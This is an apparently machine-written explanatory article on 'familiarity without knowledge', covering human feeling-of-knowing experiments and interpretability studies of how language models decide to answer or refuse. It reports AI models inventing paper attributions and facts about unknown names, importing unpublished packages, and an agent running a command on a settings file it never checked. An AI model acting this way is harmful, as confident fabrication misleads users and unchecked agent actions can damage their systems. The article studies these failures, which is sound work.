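# Familiarity without knowledge in AI systems

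## Recognising a name and knowing the facts

An AI system has familiarity without knowledge when it recognises a subject but lacks the fact that a task requires. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe a clear example in their paper series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that he did not co-write.

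Similar mistakes also appear outside questions about people, in computer code, answers drawn from documents, and plans. It is harder to say whether they all have the same cause, and answering that requires distinguishing familiarity from knowledge. Familiarity is the signal that something has come up before, whether or not any facts come with it. Knowledge, here, is the ability to produce the particular fact or correct action that the task needs. With a given book, for example, a reader can have both, either one alone, or neither.

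| | Can say who wrote it | Cannot say who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Title is familiar | *Pride and Prejudice*, which the reader has heard of and knows to be Jane Austen's | A novel the reader has seen in every bookshop window, without ever learning the author (the familiar-unknown case) |
| Title is unfamiliar | *Jane Austen's Letters*, which the reader has never heard of, though the title gives the author away | A novel the reader has never heard of |

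The trouble arises when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the facts about it. The example of the letters shows that familiarity is not just a weaker grade of knowledge. A model can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text.

### How a language model holds facts

A language model is a network of layers of simple processing units that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard account of how developers build one. They feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Further training then turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

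A model's weights hold whatever it retains from its training text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the simplest picture of this, in which one unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, another represents "in San Francisco", and a strong connection between them encodes the fact. Real models are messier. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave two mid-sized models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To find out which layers the answer "German" depended on, they overwrote the activity at Merkel's name, layer by layer, with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The answer usually depended on several non-adjacent layers, and for most facts a different set of layers could also produce it.

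In the usual account of recall, which Hochman and colleagues summarise, a model's early layers combine the parts of a name into one representation, later layers add attributes to it, and the rest of the question selects the attribute needed. If that attribute was never there, the same process still produces a next word, so the missing fact doesn't show up as a blank entry.

Models also seem to learn recognition more easily than recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, for instance that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. Throughout training, they asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right. Every model learned to judge before it learned to name, and for a time accuracy was well above chance at judging but close to zero at naming. Further training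 on unrelated facts made accuracy at naming collapse, while accuracy at judging declined more slowly. This evidence is indirect, because confirming a whole fact takes much more than finding a name familiar, but it does show that a model can recognise something it cannot yet produce.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measures familiarity and knowledge on the same names. He put one-sentence questions about famous, obscure and invented Polish athletes to four Polish models of increasing size, and measured how concentrated their internal activity was before they produced any answer. He did the same for cities, writers and musicians. Given one famous and one invented name, this measure ranked them correctly at least 95 times in 100, even in the smallest model. Under a strict marking scheme, however, the models answered fully correctly about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of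 the 42 famous athletes, from smallest to largest. That scheme failed some answers because they had been cut short, so the more lenient counts of 6, 16, 24 and 33 are probably fairer. By either count, the smallest model knew very little about the famous athletes, even though its internal activity distinguished them almost perfectly from invented ones.

Familiarity is hard to measure in other models because developers rarely disclose their training text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines it as the likelihood that related claims or names appeared in a model's training text, and estimates that likelihood from the kind of statement. Characters from well-known fiction count as familiar, and freshly constructed names as unfamiliar. This is a reasonable proxy, but a model's apparent familiarity with a name does not always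 match its exposure to it. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names.

### From recognition to action

The proposed pattern has three steps.

1. The system recognises a cue, such as a name, a topic, a code library or a type of task.
2. Recognition settles whether to go ahead. The system answers or acts, where an unfamiliar cue would have led it to decline, ask or look something up.
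3. The system fills in the missing part with something plausible.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar sequence for questions about people, in which Claude recognises a name, knows nothing else about the person, and invents a plausible answer. Anyone can observe the recognition and the invention from outside. The claim that recognising the name leads the model to answer is contested because it is a claim about cause.

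A closed-book answer comes from the model's weights alone. In retrieval, a search system first finds documents and places them in the model's input. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a command, a function or a search; software around the model carries it out and returns the result as text. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many such calls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents do this with little or no human oversight, so there may be nobody to catch a bad guess before the next step builds on it.

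In retrieval, the search returns a page about the right company, but the model gives a founding date that isn't on the page. In code, the model recognises the kind of job and imports a software package that nobody ever published, which is called a package hallucination. In tool use, an agent recognises a standard project layout and runs a command on a settings file without checking that the file exists. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a planning example in which a model is asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, recognises a question about short distances, and recommends walking.

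The car wash example fits least well. A model that recommends walking almost certainly has the information that washing a car requires the car. Hu and colleagues tested for this kind of failure by having models choose between two similar scientists based on one decisive fact. Many errors occurred even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In those cases the knowledge was available, but a stronger association overrode it. That is a different fault from lacking the knowledge, even if it looks the same to the user.

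### Failures that look similar

Plain ignorance involves no recognition. Benchmarks such as *PhantomBench* (2026) test for it by asking about concepts that do not exist. A model that describes one has made the description up, but familiarity is not the obvious explanation unless the invented term resembles a real one.

General overconfidence is easier to confuse with the pattern. An overconfident model answers whether or not a name is familiar, so its confident errors about famous people need no special explanation. Brzezinka counted only two refusals and one hedge in the Polish models' 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. The models made assertions about invented athletes almost as readily as about famous ones. Their activity carried an excellent familiarity signal, but it had almost no effect on whether they answered. Finding such a signal inside a model is therefore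 not enough to show that familiarity leads it to answer, because the model must also sometimes decline.

A model can also misremember, failing to recall a fact it learned or recalling a related one instead. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that models never stored from facts they stored but could not recall. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without first writing out any reasoning. When allowed to reason, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

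Much of what looks like missing knowledge in strong models may be knowledge they have stored but fail to recall for a given question. Under the definition used here, a fact is unknown for a task if the model cannot produce it when the task needs it, even if its weights contain it. But the remedy depends on whether the fact is stored. More time to reason may help the model recall a stored fact, but it cannot supply the name of a settings file that the agent has never seen, which the agent has to look up.

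### Measuring whether a model can tell

Abstention means declining to answer or act because the knowledge is missing. A model that abstains well needs some estimate of whether it can answer, and researchers often obtain one by asking it. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, put the question "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

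where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to each reply. They call this score a feeling of knowing, borrowing the psychologists' term for a person's judgement, before finding an answer, that they know it. For a model it is only a number, and the researchers make no claim that the model feels anything.

Suppose a model gets these scores on five questions and then has to answer them all.

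| Question | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.8 | right |
| C | 0.7 | wrong |
| D | 0.4 | right |
| E | 0.3 | wrong |

A score above 0.5 counts here as a judgement that the model can answer. Question C is then what Fu and colleagues call an illusion, because the model wrongly judges that it can answer. Question D is an omission, because the model judges that it cannot answer when its answer would have been right.

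Both counts depend on where the cut-off is set. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this by measuring only how well the scores rank the cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a question the model gets right, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In the Qwen2.5 models that Fu and colleagues tested before any extra training, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 in the smallest to 0.82 in the largest.

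Calibration is about the size of the scores. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it gets about 70% of the questions it scores at 0.7 right. In the example the average score is 0.62, close to the 60% the model gets right overall. A model with a high AUROC can still behave uselessly. If every score were halved, the order and therefore the AUROC would stay the same, but the average would fall to 0.31, and with the cut-off still at 0.5 the model would decline all five questions.

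Brzezinka's AUROCs of 0.95 and above are only for telling famous names from invented ones. When the task was to tell right answers from wrong ones among the famous names, the same measures of concentration did no better than a simple baseline, the model's uncertainty about its first word.

### What would show that familiarity is the cause

None of these measures identifies a cause. An illusion about a famous person may come from familiarity, general overconfidence or faulty recall. Comparing famous people with obscure ones doesn't help much, because fame changes several things at once. The model has encountered a famous name more often, has stored more facts about the person, and has more related material for assembling a convincing guess.

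A test needs to vary familiarity while keeping knowledge fixed. One could train a copy of a model on sentences that mention invented names but reveal nothing useful about them ("Several people asked after Maren Tolvik"), and train a second copy on the same sentences with different names. The second copy controls for the possibility that this training makes a model more likely to answer in general. One would then ask both copies where Maren Tolvik was born. Neither has the information, and both have access to any hint in the surname. If the copy trained on that name declines to answer less often, familiarity made the difference. If both decline equally often, the pattern does not hold for that model and that kind of question, however many confident errors the model makes.

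A researcher with access to a model's internals could attempt the same thing more directly, by strengthening the familiarity signal and leaving the stored facts alone. It would be hard to be sure that the signal represents familiarity and not a general willingness to answer. The researcher could also usefully run the reverse experiment, supplying the missing fact while keeping the name as familiar as before. The model should then answer about as often, with correct answers replacing the invented ones.

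## Experiments on people and the feeling of knowing

Psychologists have run both experiments on people, making a question more familiar without supplying its answer, and strengthening people's memory of the answer without making the question more familiar. They usually measure the feeling of knowing, in its original, human sense. This work shows that familiarity alone can make people more confident that they know something. It can't establish how a language model decides to answer, but researchers could copy several of its designs to study that.

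### How accurate the feeling is

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard test. A person first tries to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they miss, they predict whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it. They then take a multiple-choice test on the missed questions, with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and found the predictions fairly accurate.

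Many later studies score this accuracy with a measure called gamma. Take every pair of missed questions in which the person went on to recognise one answer but not the other. If the recognised answer had the higher rating, the pair is concordant. If it had the lower rating, the pair is discordant, and ties drop out. Then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0 on average, and a ranking that is exactly backwards gives −1. The earlier worked example with questions A to E had five concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so its gamma would be 4/6, or about 0.67. Without ties, gamma is twice the AUROC minus 1, so it is easy to convert between human results and the scores in models that Fu and colleagues named after the feeling of knowing. The human task is usually harder, though, because it leaves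 out the questions that the person answered correctly.

By the 1980s psychologists had used Hart's method in dozens of experiments, with children, students and older adults, and with material ranging from nonsense syllables to the names of entertainers. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) reports that these experiments usually found that the feeling predicts recognition reliably better than chance but far from perfectly. In the paper's first experiment, 32 students answered general-knowledge questions until each had missed 21. The students then ranked the missed questions by repeatedly picking, from sets of three, the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise. The average gamma was 0.29, meaning the ranking was right for about 65 of every 100 untied pairs of questions.

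That figure may understate how accurate the feeling is. Nelson and colleagues point out that a person can pick the right option by luck, or by ruling out the others, without recognising it. They therefore tried a second test with no options, in which the answer flashed on a screen for slightly longer each time until the student could read it. Students needed fewer flashes for answers they felt they knew, but the link was even weaker, with a gamma of 0.16.

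A feeling of knowing can save effort even if it is only a rough guide. Hart argued that someone who can tell that an answer is missing from memory can stop searching for it and learn it instead. In a study by Nelson and colleagues, students searched longer before giving up on questions where their feeling of knowing was stronger. This link was substantial when they offered no answer, but absent or reversed when they offered a wrong one. It is less clear whether the feeling causes the longer search, since a long search that turns up fragments of an answer could itself strengthen the feeling.

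Hart's explanation was that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory even when they can't recall it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this idea to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them. If people relied only on such a directory, making a question look more familiar would not change how strongly they felt they knew the answer.

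### Making the question more familiar

In 1987 Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that the feeling of knowing comes from the question rather than the answer. On this cue-familiarity account, people sense almost at once how familiar the words of a question are, and this determines whether they search their memory at all. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, describe her early experiments, in which people judged how common various words were and later saw some of those words in general-knowledge questions. Seeing the words earlier made people more inclined to think they could answer, without correspondingly improving their chance of recalling or recognising the answer.

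In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) moved the test to arithmetic, where they could control what people had learned. They gave people problems such as 23 × 27, which hardly anyone knows by heart, and repeated some of them until people began to remember the answers. Each time a problem appeared, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. They earned a much larger reward for correct retrievals.

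People could usually recall the answer when they chose to retrieve it, and usually couldn't when they chose to calculate. Hart's monitor would explain these results just as well. But Reder and Ritter also independently varied how often people saw the parts of a problem and how often they saw the whole problem. The number of exposures to the parts predicted the choice better than knowledge of the answer did. After practice on 25 + 39, for example, people were more inclined to choose retrieval for 25 × 39, a problem they had never seen. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) report in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* that people were as likely to think they knew the answers to problems with a switched operator as to the originals.

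Schunn and colleagues also raise a serious objection to this result. Someone who sees 25 × 39 might mistake it for 25 + 39 and begin to recall 64, in which case the choice would still depend on an answer, though an incorrect one.

To rule this out, Schunn and colleagues had 25 students and graduates work through multiplication problems and problems with an invented operation, written #. To calculate 52 # 34, a student adds the first digits (8) and the second digits (6), multiplies the two sums, multiplies the result by 3, and keeps the last two digits, 44. Certain problems were cut short on five of every seven appearances, when the screen went blank as soon as the student had chosen between retrieving the answer and calculating it. Students therefore saw these problems often but seldom learned anything about their answers. If students were picking up an early trace of some answer, they should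 not have chosen retrieval much for these problems. The researchers found that the choice depended on familiarity with the problem, not on whether an answer was available. In a second experiment, this held even when students had become familiar with the problems a day earlier.

Choosing to retrieve an answer is not quite the same as believing one knows it. In this version of the task, a correct, prompt retrieval earned 50 points and a correct, prompt calculation earned 5, so a student who wanted points should have tried retrieval whenever the chance of success was above roughly one in ten. But the rewards were the same for familiar and unfamiliar problems, so they can't explain why students' choices differed between the two. For studying the pattern in AI systems, the choice is arguably more useful to measure than the belief, because it determines what the person does next.

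*Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) reports the experiments closest to the pair proposed above for models. In the first two, people studied pairs of words, and later saw the first word of each pair (the cue) and tried to recall the second. They had also rated how pleasant half of the cues were. This exposure, called priming, made those cues more familiar without revealing anything about their partners. Separately, people either read the second word during study or generated it themselves, and generating a word makes it easier to remember.

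| What the researchers changed | Recall of the second word | Feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| People rated the cue for pleasantness | No effect | Rose |
| People generated the second word instead of reading it | Rose | No effect |

The top row is good evidence that familiarity causes the feeling, because the researchers chose which cues to make familiar and recall didn't change. The bottom row is harder to interpret. Schwartz and Metcalfe studied judgements about words that people failed to recall, and successful generation removes the best-learned words from that group. The remaining words may have been no better learned than the ones people only read.

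In their third experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, priming either the question or the answer raised the feeling. They thought that experiment had problems, and in a corrected fourth one, only priming the question had an effect. Koriat and Levy-Sadot also cite a 1993 study by Metcalfe and colleagues, in which making cues familiar raised the feeling but, in one experiment, also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong. Priming may therefore bring more material to mind as well as make a cue feel familiar.

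Familiarity can also affect whether people admit ignorance. Koriat and Levy-Sadot cite a 1997 study by Klin, Guzman and Levine that used questions whose answers people did not know. Making those questions more familiar slowed "don't know" responses and led more people to claim wrongly that they knew. In a later series of seven experiments, psychologists again had people rate half of the cues for pleasantness, which affected how often they replied "don't know" in recognition tests and how confident they felt. This is the nearest human counterpart to a model that stops abstaining once it recognises a name.

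### Whatever comes to mind

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, proposed that the feeling of knowing comes from the search for an answer. In his accessibility account, a failed search still turns up fragments, such as a first letter, a rhyme or a related name. People can't directly tell whether these fragments are right, so they judge whether they know the answer by how much comes to mind and how easily. Wrong fragments should therefore strengthen the feeling too.

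To test this, Koriat used strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, because people had no prior beliefs about them. Thirty students each saw 40 strings for one second each. After each string, they spent 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words, which kept them from rehearsing it, and then reported as many of its letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but one wrong letter cancelled the points for that string, which gave students a reason to leave out letters they were unsure of. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of picking out the string from eight options. Unlike Hart, Koriat asked for this rating even when students had recalled every letter correctly, because they had no independent way of knowing that they had.

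| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing (0–100) | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

The number of letters that came to mind predicted recognition about as well as the students' own ratings did, with an average gamma of 0.58 for the letters and 0.55 for the ratings. A student could have reached the same accuracy by counting those letters, without any access to the stored string.

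Koriat then compared reports with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. The report with more wrong letters came with a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, and with worse recognition in 15 of 19. On two occasions, students reported four letters that were all wrong, and their feeling of knowing averaged 90. Both times, the student had accurately remembered the string from the previous trial, with its letters in the correct order.

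These comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than the priming experiments because Koriat did not control which letters came to mind, and each average covers whichever students happened to produce that pattern. Bold students may both volunteer letters they are unsure of and give high ratings, which would produce part of the link.

The account explains why such a crude signal usually works. Of all the letters that students reported, 89% were correct. When most of what comes to mind is right, the amount is a good guide to whether one knows the answer, but it is a poor guide for questions that bring mostly wrong material to mind. Koriat (1995) sorted general-knowledge questions by how many people offered any answer, right or wrong. People who could not think of an answer had a stronger feeling of knowing for questions that many others had answered. Among questions that drew mainly wrong answers,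 the relation reversed, and people were less likely to choose the right answer on the recognition test for the questions they felt surest about.

One of Koriat's examples closely resembles the familiar-unknown case. He asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. None gave the right answer, Connecticut, and 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right state at 45% on average, but only 8% did. A different group answered the same question about the College of William and Mary, which is in Virginia. Nobody offered an answer, and people correctly felt that they did not know. Both groups had the same list of states to guess from, but only Yale was familiar enough to prompt guesses.

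### Familiarity first, then search

The Yale example suggests that the two accounts describe different stages of one process, and Koriat and Levy-Sadot built a model on that idea. The familiarity of the question produces a quick first feeling. The person gives up if that feeling is weak and searches memory if it is strong enough. The more information the search turns up, the stronger the feeling becomes, whether or not the information is correct. The person considers the content of that information only later, if at all. The number of possible answers should therefore matter mostly when the subject of the question is familiar.

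Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote general-knowledge questions in sets of four. One set covered the composer and the choreographer of two ballets, *Swan Lake* and the much less familiar *Legend of Joseph*. People can name many composers and few choreographers, so a question about the composer brings more candidates to mind. They chose 18 sets in which the four questions had been about equally hard for an earlier group of students.

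In the first experiment, 40 students tried to answer questions and then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. The estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. The students picked the right answer 28% of the time overall, where guessing would give 25%, and their success rate did not differ reliably between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Having many possible answers also raised the estimates, and raised them more when the subject was familiar, as the model implies. The pattern was the same in eight sets of questions that no student had answered correctly, so faint knowledge of the right answers is an unlikely explanation.

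In a second experiment, familiarity made students much more willing to bet on their answers but no more accurate. Sixty students saw each question and chose whether their later answer to it should count. In the later test, they picked between two options, gaining a point if they were right and losing one if they were wrong. Half of the students had to decide immediately whether to bet, and took about 2.2 seconds on average. They bet on 60% of the questions about familiar subjects and 22% of those about unfamiliar ones, but were later right about 45% of the time on both. This was slightly below chance because the wrong option was always the most common mistake from the first experiment.

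The model's sequence of stages has less support. If people search only after a first impression, the number of possible answers should have had little effect on immediate decisions, but it raised acceptance there too. The same effect appeared in another 20 students who were pressed to answer even faster, in about 1.7 seconds. Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that some associations come to mind automatically while a person reads the question. This is plausible, but they added the explanation after seeing the results. They also cite a 1997 study of the tip-of-the-tongue state by Schwartz and Smith, in which extra information mattered only when the cue was unfamiliar, and they could not explain why its result differed from theirs. There is good evidence that familiarity and accessibility both raise the feeling of knowing, but it is not settled how they combine or in what order.

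These experiments also did not manipulate familiarity. Koriat and Levy-Sadot chose topics that were already familiar or unfamiliar, and *Swan Lake* differs from *The Legend of Joseph* in more than familiarity. A student may know the plot, period or country of a famous ballet, and any of these could encourage a guess. Matching the questions for difficulty removes one rival explanation but not others. Comparisons of famous and obscure names in language models have the same weakness. Only priming, or repeated exposure to parts of a problem, changes how often a person has met the material while keeping the material the same.

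### False fame and claims to impossible knowledge

People also mistake familiarity for evidence of things other than a stored answer, such as fame. In 1989 the psychologist Larry Jacoby and his colleagues had people read a list of names and told them that nobody on it was famous. Participants later saw these names mixed with new ones, some of them famous, and judged which were famous. Soon after reading the list, they could remember that a name came from it and rule it out. A day later, they were more likely to call a name from the list famous than an equally obscure name they had never seen. In a related experiment, the team produced the same error without the delay by having people read the list while doing a second task.

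This design isolates familiarity unusually well because the researchers chose which obscure names people would read, and reading them taught people only that the names did not belong to anyone famous. Remembering where they had read a name protected people from taking its familiarity as a sign of fame, even though the name was presumably at least as familiar straight after reading as it was a day later. However, judging that a name is famous falls some way short of claiming to know a fact, and outside the laboratory it is reasonable to infer that a familiar name is well known.

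Overclaiming means claiming knowledge of things that do not exist. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then how well they knew various financial concepts, some of them invented. People who rated their own financial knowledge highly claimed more knowledge of the invented concepts, whatever their actual knowledge. The tendency was subject-specific, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology in particular. Warning people that some concepts were fictitious did not weaken the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming, which suggests that they were not just trying to impress the researchers.

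Those results are correlations. People who rate themselves highly may simply use the top of every scale, although this would not easily explain why overclaiming is specific to a subject. In the last study, Atir and colleagues therefore changed how much people thought they knew, by giving some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more geography, and they then claimed more familiarity with places that do not exist.

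The quiz is good evidence that confidence in one's own expertise can cause overclaiming, but not that familiarity can, because researchers had not shown people the invented places beforehand. If anything, feeling expert led people to report that unknown names were familiar. A claim to recognise a name is therefore an unreliable measure of familiarity in people, as it is in language models.

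## What researchers find inside language models

Researchers with access to a model's weights can measure the activity that accompanies a familiar name, strengthen or weaken it, and run the same question again. In several models, this turns refusals into invented answers, or answers into refusals. Psychologists can make a question more familiar to a person and see how the person's confidence changes, but they can't adjust the feeling of familiarity directly.

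### Features and steering

Every layer of a model produces a list of numbers for each word of a text, 2,560 in the small model Qwen3-4B. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because models seem to spread each concept over many numbers. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed combinations of the numbers. A feature is a direction that becomes active in contexts a person would recognise as alike, such as mentions of basketball. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, so a label like "unknown name" is their interpretation.

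Steering means adding some of a feature to the model's activity, or taking some away, and letting the later layers carry on from the altered numbers. If x is the activity, d the direction and α the size of the push, then

new x = x + αd.

Suppose a layer's activity consisted of only two numbers, (3, 1), and the feature's direction was (0.6, 0.8). The amount of the feature present is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding 5 times the direction changes the activity to (6, 5) and the amount to 7.6, while subtracting 2.6 times the direction reduces the amount to 0.

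The simplest way to find a direction is to average the model's activity over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to reconstruct the model's activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time.

Measuring a feature shows only what it correlates with. To test whether the output can depend on it, researchers steer the model, which means strengthening or weakening the feature and seeing whether the output changes. A large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model, so careful researchers also test random changes of the same size.

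### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from an online database and had the model complete statements about them. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

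Sparse autoencoders revealed features that were active almost only on familiar names or almost only on unfamiliar ones. One responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same features separated familiar from unfamiliar names for all four kinds of subject, and the features that did this best were in the middle layers.

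The team then steered the chat version of the smaller model while asking it 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they raised the unknown-subject feature, the model refused nearly all of them. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Raising the known-subject feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

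The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Assistant training therefore probably linked refusal to a recognition signal that the model already had.

This is good evidence that the features can control refusals, but it doesn't separate familiarity from knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues sorted subjects by the facts the model could recall about them, so the features may mark names with facts available rather than merely familiar names. Raising the unknown-subject feature also made later layers pay less attention to the name when extracting facts about it, so the push interfered with recall as well as encouraging refusal. The Wilson Brown case avoids that problem because there are no facts about him to recall, but pushes of that kind had the weaker effect. The pushes were also large, about twice the size of the model's ordinary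 activity in those layers.

### Refusing by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the false attribution to Andrej Karpathy and traces refusals feature by feature. The researchers built a replacement network that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features, and worked out which features drove the next word of a reply. The imitation is imperfect, so this tracing only suggests how the real model works. They tested its results by strengthening and suppressing features in the real model.

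When the model was only continuing a text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about any Michael Batkin, but a sport was the most likely kind of word to come next. When a user asked it as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues propose that the following circuit causes the difference.

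1. Any question put to the assistant activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. Any name activates "unknown name" features, which push the same way.
3. A name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the features in steps 1 and 2.
4. With the refusal suppressed, features related to sport and to Jordan produce "Basketball". For Batkin, nothing suppresses the refusal.

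On this account the model refuses unless recognition stops it. The experiments mostly agree.

| Question | Ordinary reply | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declined | Raised "known answer" and "known entity" | Named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Suppressed "known answer" | Sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" |
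| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Raised "unknown name" | Did not refuse |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declined | Raised "known answer" | Invented an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Named a paper he did not write | Suppressed "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually refused |

Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, is less well known than Karpathy, and his name activated none of the "known answer" features. Karpathy's name activated several, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model stopped naming a paper. This is the most direct evidence so far for the proposed pattern, because a signal tied to recognising the name was preventing a refusal that would have been correct.

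This is still a single example, and it doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact. The model may have stored the titles of Karpathy's real papers and failed to recall one, as strong models often do in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

Lindsey and colleagues had to make changes that were large compared with the features' ordinary activity, and raising "unknown name" for Jordan did not produce the refusal they expected, so they conclude that the circuit is only part of the explanation. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The study shows that this mechanism exists in one model for some questions, but not how often it accounts for invented answers.

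Other models may not refuse by default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models from five developers. Just before each reply began, they took the model's highest score for any word that would start an answer and subtracted its highest score for any word that would start an admission of ignorance. The sign of this difference matched whether the model then answered or admitted ignorance in 97.6% of cases. On unanswerable questions, the difference was positive, favouring an answer, 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

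Researchers traced the difference to typically about 5% of each model's components. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components cut wrongful answers by about a third but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%. Even multiplying these components' output by 1,000 did not eliminate wrongful answers.

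An early lean towards answering followed by a late correction is nearly the reverse of the order in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and questions differ. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody can answer, or that came with a text that didn't contain the answer, so an unfamiliar name was not usually the reason to abstain.

Their results show that a model can contain information about what it doesn't know and fail to use it. A small classifier that read the same components was 12 percentage points more accurate at judging whether questions were answerable than the models' own first-word preferences were.

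### Familiarity or willingness to answer

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) partly tested whether such pushes change familiarity or only a general willingness to answer. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in one name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented *Starlight Reverie*. They then subtracted Qwen3-4B's average activity on the real names from its average on the invented ones. Adding the resulting direction to the model's middle layers made it decline more questions, including answerable ones, and subtracting the direction made the model decline fewer. Random directions had no such effect.

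The team found comparable directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. The directions overlapped, and steering with one taken from one kind of question also changed how often the model declined the other kinds. So making a name "less familiar" in this model works at least partly by changing a tendency to decline that is unrelated to names.

Brzezinka's study of the four Polish models, which belong to the Bielik family, involved no steering but has better controls for what the signal picks up. Each model received 504 questions, covering 126 names in each of four subjects. One of his measures of concentration takes the activity a of every unit in a layer at the end of the question, converts it to shares, and adds up the squared shares:

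p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j², concentration = Σ p_i².

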